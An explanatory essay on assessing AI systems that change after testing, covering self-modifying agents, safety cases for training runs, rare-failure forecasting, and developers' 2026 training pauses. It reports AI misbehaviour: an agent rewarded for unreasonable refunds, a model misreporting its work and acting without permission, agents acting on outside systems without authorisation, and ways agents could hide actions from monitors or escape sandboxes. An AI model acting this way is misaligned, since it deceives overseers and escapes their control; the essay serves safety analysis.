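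Safety fell gradually in models that the researchers trained for 200 steps and tested every 10, but a simulated customer service agent that learned from memory remained stable for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated sharply. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Regular tests can reveal a gradual decline, but developers also need to check the agent's memory whenever an unusual action earns a high reward. The researchers used only ten test requests each time, and ten safe answers out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

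In the tool experiment, agents built on eight models did two tasks in a row. The first led the agent to write a tool, and the second offered a chance to reuse it where security mattered. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Scanning each tool when the agent creates it would therefore miss almost half of the failures. The experiment measured only how common the problem is, since it had no earlier version for comparison.

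Agents were also poor at rejecting outside software with hidden malicious code. The best model refused 7.3% of it, though an explicit instruction to assess safety raised this to 69%. These results show that an agent which was safe at the start, and has since been selected only for its performance, needs new safety tests, but they don't show that self-modification must reduce safety.

### Company models that work on their successors

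"Darwin Gödel Machine" leaves retraining the language model for future work because it takes so much computing. AI companies already run a larger loop that includes retraining. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code.

The share of code a model writes only roughly indicates how much of its successor it determines. A model may write every line of a program that a person has specified in detail, or just a few lines that determine how the next model learns. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, people kept control of the problem and the scoring, both of which the Darwin Gödel Machine also held fixed. Forecasters would learn more from separate figures for how often models propose the experiments, write the tests and approve the changes.

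Companies also have much less data about descendants. A self-modifying coding agent can produce 80 versions in two weeks, while a company releases only a few models a year, and people change the data, hardware and training methods between them. These are too few generations to calculate whether a model's score predicts the quality of its successors. The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also suggest that a scaffold that models have developed around the present model may help the next model more or less than it helps the present one.

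### Tracing a later version to its causes

The archive of a self-modifying agent shows which version came from which. To find out why a later version behaves as it does, developers need to store more than the code:

| What to store for each version | What developers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Its parent, and exact copies of the model, prompts, memory and tools | Everything that changed |
| The proposed change, with the logs or feedback behind it | Why the system made the change |
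| Results on each test task, with the number of attempts and any random seeds | Whether a difference in scores could be chance |
| The gate's version and decision, and the name of anyone who approved the change | How the change got through |
| Versions that failed or that the gate rejected | How often the system proposes bad changes |

The same list applies to a company's models, plus the training data and the earlier models' contributions. Developers should keep these files where the system can't edit them. A hyperagent's own notes are useful, but its explanation of a drop in score is a hypothesis for people to test.

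If a safety score fell suddenly somewhere in a line of 64 versions, developers can test the middle version, see which half contains the fall, and repeat. Six tests are enough to find the version where the score fell, if each test is large enough to show the fall clearly. If the score declined gradually, developers have to test many versions and look for the changes that contributed most.

To test which change in that version caused the fall, developers can undo one change in an otherwise identical copy and repeat the test, much as the hyperagent researchers moved the meta agent and the task agent separately. They should also try undoing it in the latest version. If the unsafe behaviour remains there, later changes are enough to sustain it without the original change.

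## Assessing safety before the final system exists

A safety assessment describes one version of a system in one setting, but developers often need it to make decisions about a version that does not exist yet. If they test a checkpoint on day 30 of a 100-day training run and find it harmless, they have learned how the day-30 model behaves with the prompts and tools used in the test. By day 100 the model's parameters will have changed, and the developers may then connect it to the internet or give it a memory.

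Developers need to assess a model's safety before the final version exists, because the model can cause harm during training. During reinforcement learning, models run code and use tools, and some of these actions could affect other people's computers. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets capability thresholds at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, the policy requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

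### A safety case for a training run

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation often use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope (which system, users and safeguards it covers), the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. The developer therefore has to report which tests the system passed and also explain why a system that passes them is safe enough.

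In one illustration, the objective is to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried.

Buhl and colleagues mainly discuss deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training and calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, because unforeseen complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The measures listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include checking training tasks so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating, isolating it from outside systems,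 and monitoring its actions live. They also include tracking how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and setting a rate at which the run may not go ahead.

Written as claims, evidence and assumptions, a case for one more training run might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before the run | Assumption | Rests on a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint does not try to get round its restrictions | Tests and logs of that checkpoint | The tests would bring out such attempts | No |
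| The run will not teach the model to do so | Reviews of the training tasks, smaller runs on the same tasks | The full run will change behaviour as the smaller runs did | Yes |
| The model will not become able to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in | Capability trends, attacks on the sandbox by current models | The trend continues, and the safety margin covers the error | Yes |
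| Monitors will notice an attempt | Trials with planted attempts | The model's written reasoning stays informative throughout the run | Yes |
| Staff can stop the run quickly | Drills with the stop control | The control works whatever the model does | Partly |

A single bad forecast can undermine several safety claims at once. Suppose developers estimate a 10% chance that the model tries to break out, a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that monitors miss it. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.05%. If the model turns out far more capable than they expected, the figures might be 20%, 40% and 50%, and the risk would be 4%. If the developers think there is a 10% chance of such a surprise, they should put the overall risk at about 0.45%, nine times the first estimate. About 90% of that risk comes from the possibility that the forecast is wrong, so before requesting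 more tests of the starting checkpoint, reviewers should ask how often similar forecasts have been wrong.

Outside assessors have begun to test parts of OpenAI's argument. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

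- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Assessors can check claims about what happened in training and internal use against records, and they can run the tests themselves. The claim about detectability also covers attempts nobody has seen, so records can support it only indirectly. For a model still in training, every claim becomes a forecast once training resumes.

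According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI also proposed that several senior leaders should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Other guidelines call for written dissents, in which colleagues describe before the run how it might go wrong. These dissents are particularly useful for claims that rest on forecasts, because they bring out assumptions that the project team may no longer notice.

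In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the same blogger calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, since a developer can only list risks somebody has thought of.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how safety reviews continue after training. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to outside customers. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's dispositions. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on those dispositions and on controls built into the surrounding system. Each review therefore has to use evidence from a more restricted setting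 to decide whether to trust the model in a less restricted one. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it had no internet access to misuse.

### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case can become wrong if the system changes after the case is written. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposed software that links the claims in a case to measurements and helps developers revise the case when the measurements change. They borrowed the method from work on self-driving vehicles. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, on the grounds that it solves fewer than 20% of a set of test problems. If a later checkpoint solves 23%, the software would mark that claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

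This makes it harder for a developer to overlook a result, but it works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down and found a way to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a simpler version, in which the company records its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risks and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that an assumption OpenAI had relied on to keep training safe proved false that September.

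Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in established practice start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for instead justifying a finished model on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because it didn't crash in tests. For a language model, such decisions might include changing pre-training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or assessing the risks of an architecture with hidden reasoning before building it. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the developer has already decided.

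The criticism matters even more for unfinished systems, because early design decisions are much of what an assessor has to examine. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address it by requiring the argument before a run continues, but they cover only the reinforcement learning stage. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because a choice made in pre-training may affect the model's behaviour in every later stage.

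Buhl and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm developers' judgement and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Neither side has the data to settle this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective.

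### Coping with changes after an assessment

Developers and regulators have three main ways to handle a system that will change after they assess it, and each requires a different prediction:

| Approach | What someone has to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assess every frozen version anew | How a version that exists will behave in use | Too slow for systems that change often |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Which changes will come, and which tests would expose a bad one | New abilities may fall outside the tests |
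| Rely on safeguards that hold whatever the system becomes | The most that the system could become able to do | A capable enough system may defeat them |

### Assessing every frozen version anew

Aviation regulators have so far focused mostly on frozen systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. With a frozen model, every aircraft runs the version that engineers tested. If a model adapted in flight, two aircraft delivered with identical software could behave differently a month later, and neither would match the tested version.

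Fixing a language model agent's parameters is not enough to ensure that it stays as safe as it was when tested. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated customer service agent became less safe because of what it had stored in its memory. The developer therefore also has to freeze the agent's prompts, tools and memory, or reset them to their tested state before each use.

Frequent changes make full assessments impractical. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced nearly six agents a day. Companies release fewer versions, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that they increasingly update models without full retraining. OpenAI responded with automated tests backed by more thorough reviews, and it can reopen an assessment when new data appear. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic instead publishes a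 Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, the threats they pose and its past decisions. Periodic reports can reveal problems that a model-by-model approach misses, such as the combined effect of several models on the company's own research. But a version that appears just after a report may be in use for months before the next one.

A developer can use a new assessment of a frozen version to decide whether to deploy it. That assessment can't settle whether to continue training, because the developer has to make that decision before the next version exists.

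### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes along with the device itself. Congress explicitly authorised this in 2022. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

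If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The device also has to keep its intended use, so a plan can't turn a tool for reading X-rays into one that prescribes drugs. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those people install, so a plan could in principle cover a device that keeps learning.

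Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and plans to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The company's protocol requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for an update's detection rate to be at least 90%. The updated software finds 930 out of 1,000 cases that the company kept out of training. Its detection rate is 93%, with an interval from about 91.4% to 94.6%, so the update passes. If the company had tested only 200 cases and the software had found 186, the rate would also be 93%, but the interval would start at about 89.5% and the update would fail.

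A poorly designed protocol could still allow a bad update. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases came from the new scanner, and the software found 82 of them and 848 of the other 900. The total is still 930, but the software misses almost one in five cases on the scanner that prompted the update. The protocol therefore also needs a limit for each type of scanner. It needs a limit that stays fixed from one update to the next, too. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the rule.

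Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The Act regulates general-purpose models under separate rules that don't require this assessment, so a developer could not use Article 43(4) to get a future language model approved.

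The X-ray plan works because the task is narrow. The input is always a chest X-ray, doctors can establish the right answer, and the main errors are missed cases and false alarms. A general-purpose model's inputs and errors can't be listed this way, and its developers usually train it further to give it new abilities. They also can't assume that a small, well-described change will have small effects. For example, a protocol that tested only programming would have approved the models that showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

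The method works better for parts of a system with a narrow job, such as a classifier that screens requests about biological weapons. Its developer can choose a fixed set of requests, decide which ones the classifier should block, and test each update much as the X-ray company does.

A developer's leaders could also approve a plan for a training run that specifies the training tasks and a maximum amount of compute, on condition that checkpoints stay below stated scores on dangerous tasks. If a checkpoint exceeded a limit, the approval would lapse. Buhl and colleagues describe something similar for deployed models. Their example of a safety case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolds, and for further training with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. Such limits are worth having, but they restrict only what the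 developer measures, so a model could stay within all of them and still acquire a harmful disposition that no test covers.

### Relying on safeguards that hold whatever the system becomes

A developer can restrict what any system in its position could do, instead of predicting what a particular system will do. Aviation engineers call one form of this run-time assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple, fully tested monitor checks its speed, height and angle. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. The engineers don't need to know how the complex controller works, or how it might change, as long as the monitor and the backup work.

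OpenAI's rules for training follow the same reasoning. According to OpenAI's November account, frontier models train without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a barrier around the whole computing cluster. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers also inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computation it monitors, which is modest if the alternative is to depend on a forecast of the model's dispositions.

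Unlike an aircraft, a model might learn to deceive its monitor. A more capable model may find a flaw in a sandbox that its predecessors missed, or write reasoning that looks harmless to a classifier. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which is a sensible test, but the model in training may be stronger than any of them. These safeguards therefore still depend on a forecast, although an easier one, because the developer has to estimate only the upper limit of the model's abilities and not which of them it will use.

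Some barriers depend less than others on how capable the model is. A computer with no physical connection to the internet is harder to escape from than one behind a software filter, however capable the model. But people eventually have to take something out of the isolated environment, even if only the parameters or code the model has written. If the model puts a hidden flaw in that code, isolation during training will not protect the people who run it. Strict isolation also prevents most useful work, so the safeguard is strongest during research and weakens as the company gives the model more to do.

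### Estimating rare failures

Rare failures are hard to rule out even in a version that already exists. After 10,000 safe answers in a row, a model could still fail on about three in 10,000 similar requests. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures daily.

The objective in Buhl and colleagues' example is far stricter: the probability that a deployment causes a disaster must be less than one in ten million per year. To show this with 95% confidence by observation alone, a developer would have to watch about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Any support for such a figure therefore has to include an argument about how a disaster would have to happen.

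An ordinary test records whether a request produced a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each request's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. Testers can calculate *p* from the model's probabilities for its tokens if the behaviour is a particular piece of text, or estimate it by sampling many answers if it is not. A request with a *p* of one in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its *p* shows how close the model comes to failing.

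The researchers convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare extremes, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. The tester fits this line to the highest scores in a small test. Among *n* requests, the worst one should score at about the level where *S* = 1/*n*, so the tester can extend the line to see how bad the worst of a much larger number will be.

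For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a *p* of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
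| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably see no failures. But a million requests would probably include one that produces the harmful behaviour about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours that included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they were based on, and most estimates of the worst request's risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is too imprecise to confirm that a very small risk is acceptable, but precise enough to warn a developer that a model that passed every test will fail in use.

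The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who searches for weaknesses will find worse ones than a random sample contains, and the scores cannot reveal a hidden trigger that is absent from the test requests. The method also predicts only how the same model will respond to more requests, not how a later version will behave. A developer could apply it to several checkpoints and extrapolate the trend, but this would combine two uncertain forecasts. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

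### Arguing from a similar earlier model

The most natural evidence about an unfinished model is the record of the one before it. If the same company trained both with similar methods and data, and millions of people have used the earlier one without a disaster, it makes sense to take that record into account when assessing the new one. The record also includes requests and accidents that no tester would have invented. Regulators accept similar arguments in other fields. In the US, for example, manufacturers can bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

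Smaller training runs provide similar evidence. Help Net Security reported that while OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A small run can use the same tasks and scoring as the large one, so it may be a better guide to the effects of training than an older model.

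Safety evidence from an earlier model is weakest when that model was safe because it lacked an ability. A model that can't find flaws in software will never attack a hospital's computers, whatever its dispositions, so its record offers no reassurance about a successor that can find them. The record is more relevant if the earlier model often had the chance to cause harm and didn't, but only if the new training has preserved its dispositions.

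A new model may not behave like its predecessor, even when the two seem similar. thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. It was less honest than its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these differences by testing the new model. The two models came less than a month apart and had nearly the same name, so it would have looked reasonable to assume the new one was as safe as the old one.

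When each model's safety case relies on the previous model's, small risks add up. If ten independent steps are each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. Developers can limit this build-up of risk by comparing each new model with an early, thoroughly tested one as well as with its predecessor.

Developers can also give the old and new models the same tests and look for claims in the old safety case that the new results don't support. If the new model writes shorter reasoning, for instance, the old evidence that monitors can read its intentions no longer applies, and the developer has to collect new evidence. Where the results match, the old model's record is still some evidence about the new one, but the developer should state how much weight it gets. For example, a developer might treat a million incident-free conversations with the old model as equivalent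 to 10,000 with the new one. That choice is debatable, but stating it lets reviewers challenge it.

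## Deciding when to pause or end development

If reviewers reject the safety case for a training run, the developer has to decide what to stop and for how long. News reports use loose terms for these decisions. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, wrote that the company was scrapping the release. The differences matter because each decision leaves different risks in place:

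| Decision | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a run | Starts training later than planned | Other models and research go on as before |
| Pause a run | Stops training at a checkpoint and may resume from it | Someone could steal or misuse the checkpoint |
| Withhold a model | Finishes the model but does not release it | The company may still use it internally |
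| End a line of work | Gives up a model or method for good | Another developer may take it up |

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but did not end that line of work, since it hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model.

### How forecast error enters a stopping rule

Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold of 70 on a test of hacking skills. The latest checkpoint scored 56, and the developer forecasts a score of 63 at the next test. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard error *s*, the chance that the model will have crossed the threshold by then is

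1 − Φ((70 − 63)/*s*)

Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. The chance is about 8% with a standard error of 5 and about 24% with a standard error of 10. A developer who tolerates a 10% chance therefore continues in the first case and stops in the second, although the forecast is 63 in both.

The same calculation gives the safety margin, the distance the developer has to keep between the last measured score and the threshold:

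safety margin = expected rise + *z* × *s*

The value of *z* depends on the chance of crossing that the developer tolerates, and is 1.28 for 10%. With an expected rise of 7 points, the margins are:

| Tolerated chance of crossing | Margin if *s* = 5 | Margin if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 18.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.1% | 22.5 | 37.9 |

The checkpoint is 14 points below the threshold, so it satisfies only the first of these six margins. The developer with the less accurate forecast could instead train half as far and test again. The expected score at that point is 59.5. If errors accumulate like independent random steps, the standard error falls to about 7 points and the chance of crossing the threshold falls to about 7%.

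The tolerated chance of crossing the threshold should depend on how much more damage crossing would do than stopping. If it would do ten times as much, it makes sense to stop once the chance exceeds one in ten. If it would do a thousand times as much, the limit is one in a thousand, and neither developer should continue.

The developer should base the standard error on its record of past forecasts. An error of 5 to 10 points is realistic, given that the SWE-bench forecast for early 2026 missed by about six. The record may also show a bias. If earlier forecasts were on average 3 points too low, the developer should expect 66 instead of 63, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to 21% even with a standard error of 5.

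A change in the speed of progress can undermine the rule more than either of these errors. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the model in the example improved at twice the expected speed, its expected score at the next test would be 70, and the chance of crossing would be 50%.

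### Thresholds set in advance

A developer who chooses the threshold before seeing the result finds it harder to explain the result away. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in advance, but people still have to interpret them. The Critical threshold for hacking, for example, is a description rather than a score. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

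A company that sets a threshold can also move it. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. If a model reached a higher risk level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company had to take temporary measures such as weakening the model or postponing its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In February 2025, staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic delayed the release for almost a week to run tests, found the model less capable than feared, and released it.

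Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. But a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Predicting whether Anthropic will pause now requires forecasting its rivals' progress as well as its own.

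*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone. Outside control would make it harder to move a threshold, but it would not help with a risk that had no threshold.

### Stops that followed test results

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Acting when tests cannot rule out that a system has crossed a threshold has much the same effect as keeping a safety margin, but it gives outsiders no number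 to check.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), work on Astra restarted in stages, beginning with safety research. By 18 August, some of the model's training and testing met the new requirements, but staff still had to move many other jobs into more secure environments. Jobs could resume because their environments had become safer, rather than because Astra had turned out to be less capable.

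GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its dispositions, doing worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of deception and of whether it stayed within its authority. OpenAI's head of safety systems told NPR that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful in an agent, but it can also lead the agent to continue when it should ask for permission. The comparison with the previous model revealed these problems, which a threshold for hacking or biology capabilities would have missed.

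OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused the week before. The release has not resumed, and OpenAI plans to do further reinforcement learning on the base model. That makes sense if the later stage of training caused the problem, but the new version will need fresh tests, as does any model retrained after a failed test.

### Stops that followed incidents

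In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside computer systems without permission, and some of the Anthropic sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

After the first of its incidents, in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened the research environments, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. It had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, and some training with tools fell outside that category.

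After another incident in September, OpenAI began a second pause, which lasted less than two weeks and covered the training of its most capable models. The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

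The attempted break-outs are better evidence than a promise because they revealed unknown flaws. But OpenAI judged for itself when it had done enough. Three weeks after the restart, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

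Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic paused only its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, for several weeks, along with some hacking tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a broader pause in the training of unreleased models, but the company's stock market filing supports the narrower account.

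Most of the reinforcement learning resumed after Anthropic added live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. At the end of August, some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work. These criteria are a more definite condition for restarting work than a general statement of confidence, although Anthropic both wrote them and judged whether the teams had met them.

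### A delay to protect a model that did not exist yet

In late November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. This is therefore mainly a security case, and the delay came when waiting carried the least risk, because nobody can steal a model before it exists.

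The October stock market filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to guard against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the two delays as one, which seems likely. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. The objection is fair, although Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in the filing would expose the company to legal action.

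Anthropic had not started pre-training its new AI model by the beginning of December, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many remain.

The company has also postponed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Tech Trenches reports that the pause covers some newer models and will last until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

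Delaying one training run slows a company by less than the length of the delay, because its other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He finds that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, and the estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will speed up research. The delay is still useful if the company spends the time securing the model's parameters.

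### Stops based on forecasts

OpenAI's hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run comes closest to the stopping rule above. The July incident and Astra's test results prompted the hold, but the company wanted to know how a model would behave after a much larger run. It trained and tested models on a smaller scale to find out, and to check its safeguards.

In the numerical example, the developer would hold the run to try to reduce the standard error from 10 to 5. If the forecast stayed at 63, the chance of crossing would fall from 24% to 8% and the run could go ahead. If the new evidence raised the forecast to 66, the chance would still be 21% and the run could not go ahead. Such a hold is useful only if the developer is prepared to act on either result.

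OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. When it announced the hold, it asked for more evidence of alignment but did not name a score or failure rate that the smaller runs had to achieve. The evidence from small runs also has limits. Khatri and colleagues' forecasts for reinforcement learning extended over only a doubling of compute, and they predicted the share of problems solved, not whether a model would stay within its instructions.

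Anthropic's new waiting period is based on a longer-range forecast. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Amodei expects that models may soon be able to build their successors without people, and the wait is meant to slow that process before it starts. Lifland estimates that keeping to the rule throughout such an acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The rule would gain more time than the six-week delay because it would apply to one model after another.

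### From unpredictability to stopping

Unpredictability alone does not justify stopping all work on more capable AI, though some people argue that it does. Nobody can list a chess program's moves in advance, and this is no reason to switch it off. For unpredictability to justify stopping, the possible results must include serious harm, and that harm must come before anyone detects it, be impossible to undo, and become easier to foresee if developers wait.

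The claim about prediction holds for only some properties. Developers forecast loss well, and scores on familiar benchmarks fairly well over modest increases in compute. They are much worse at forecasting a model's dispositions and any abilities that smaller models lack. Since these properties matter most for safety, the claim is stronger than the success of scaling laws might suggest.

Whether harm would come before detection depends on the monitoring. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system picking up worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A model could do a lot in that hour, and detection can take far longer, as the 2026 sessions that lasted 10 hours or more show. Those sessions did not end in catastrophe, but they are a reason to doubt that staff will always notice in time.

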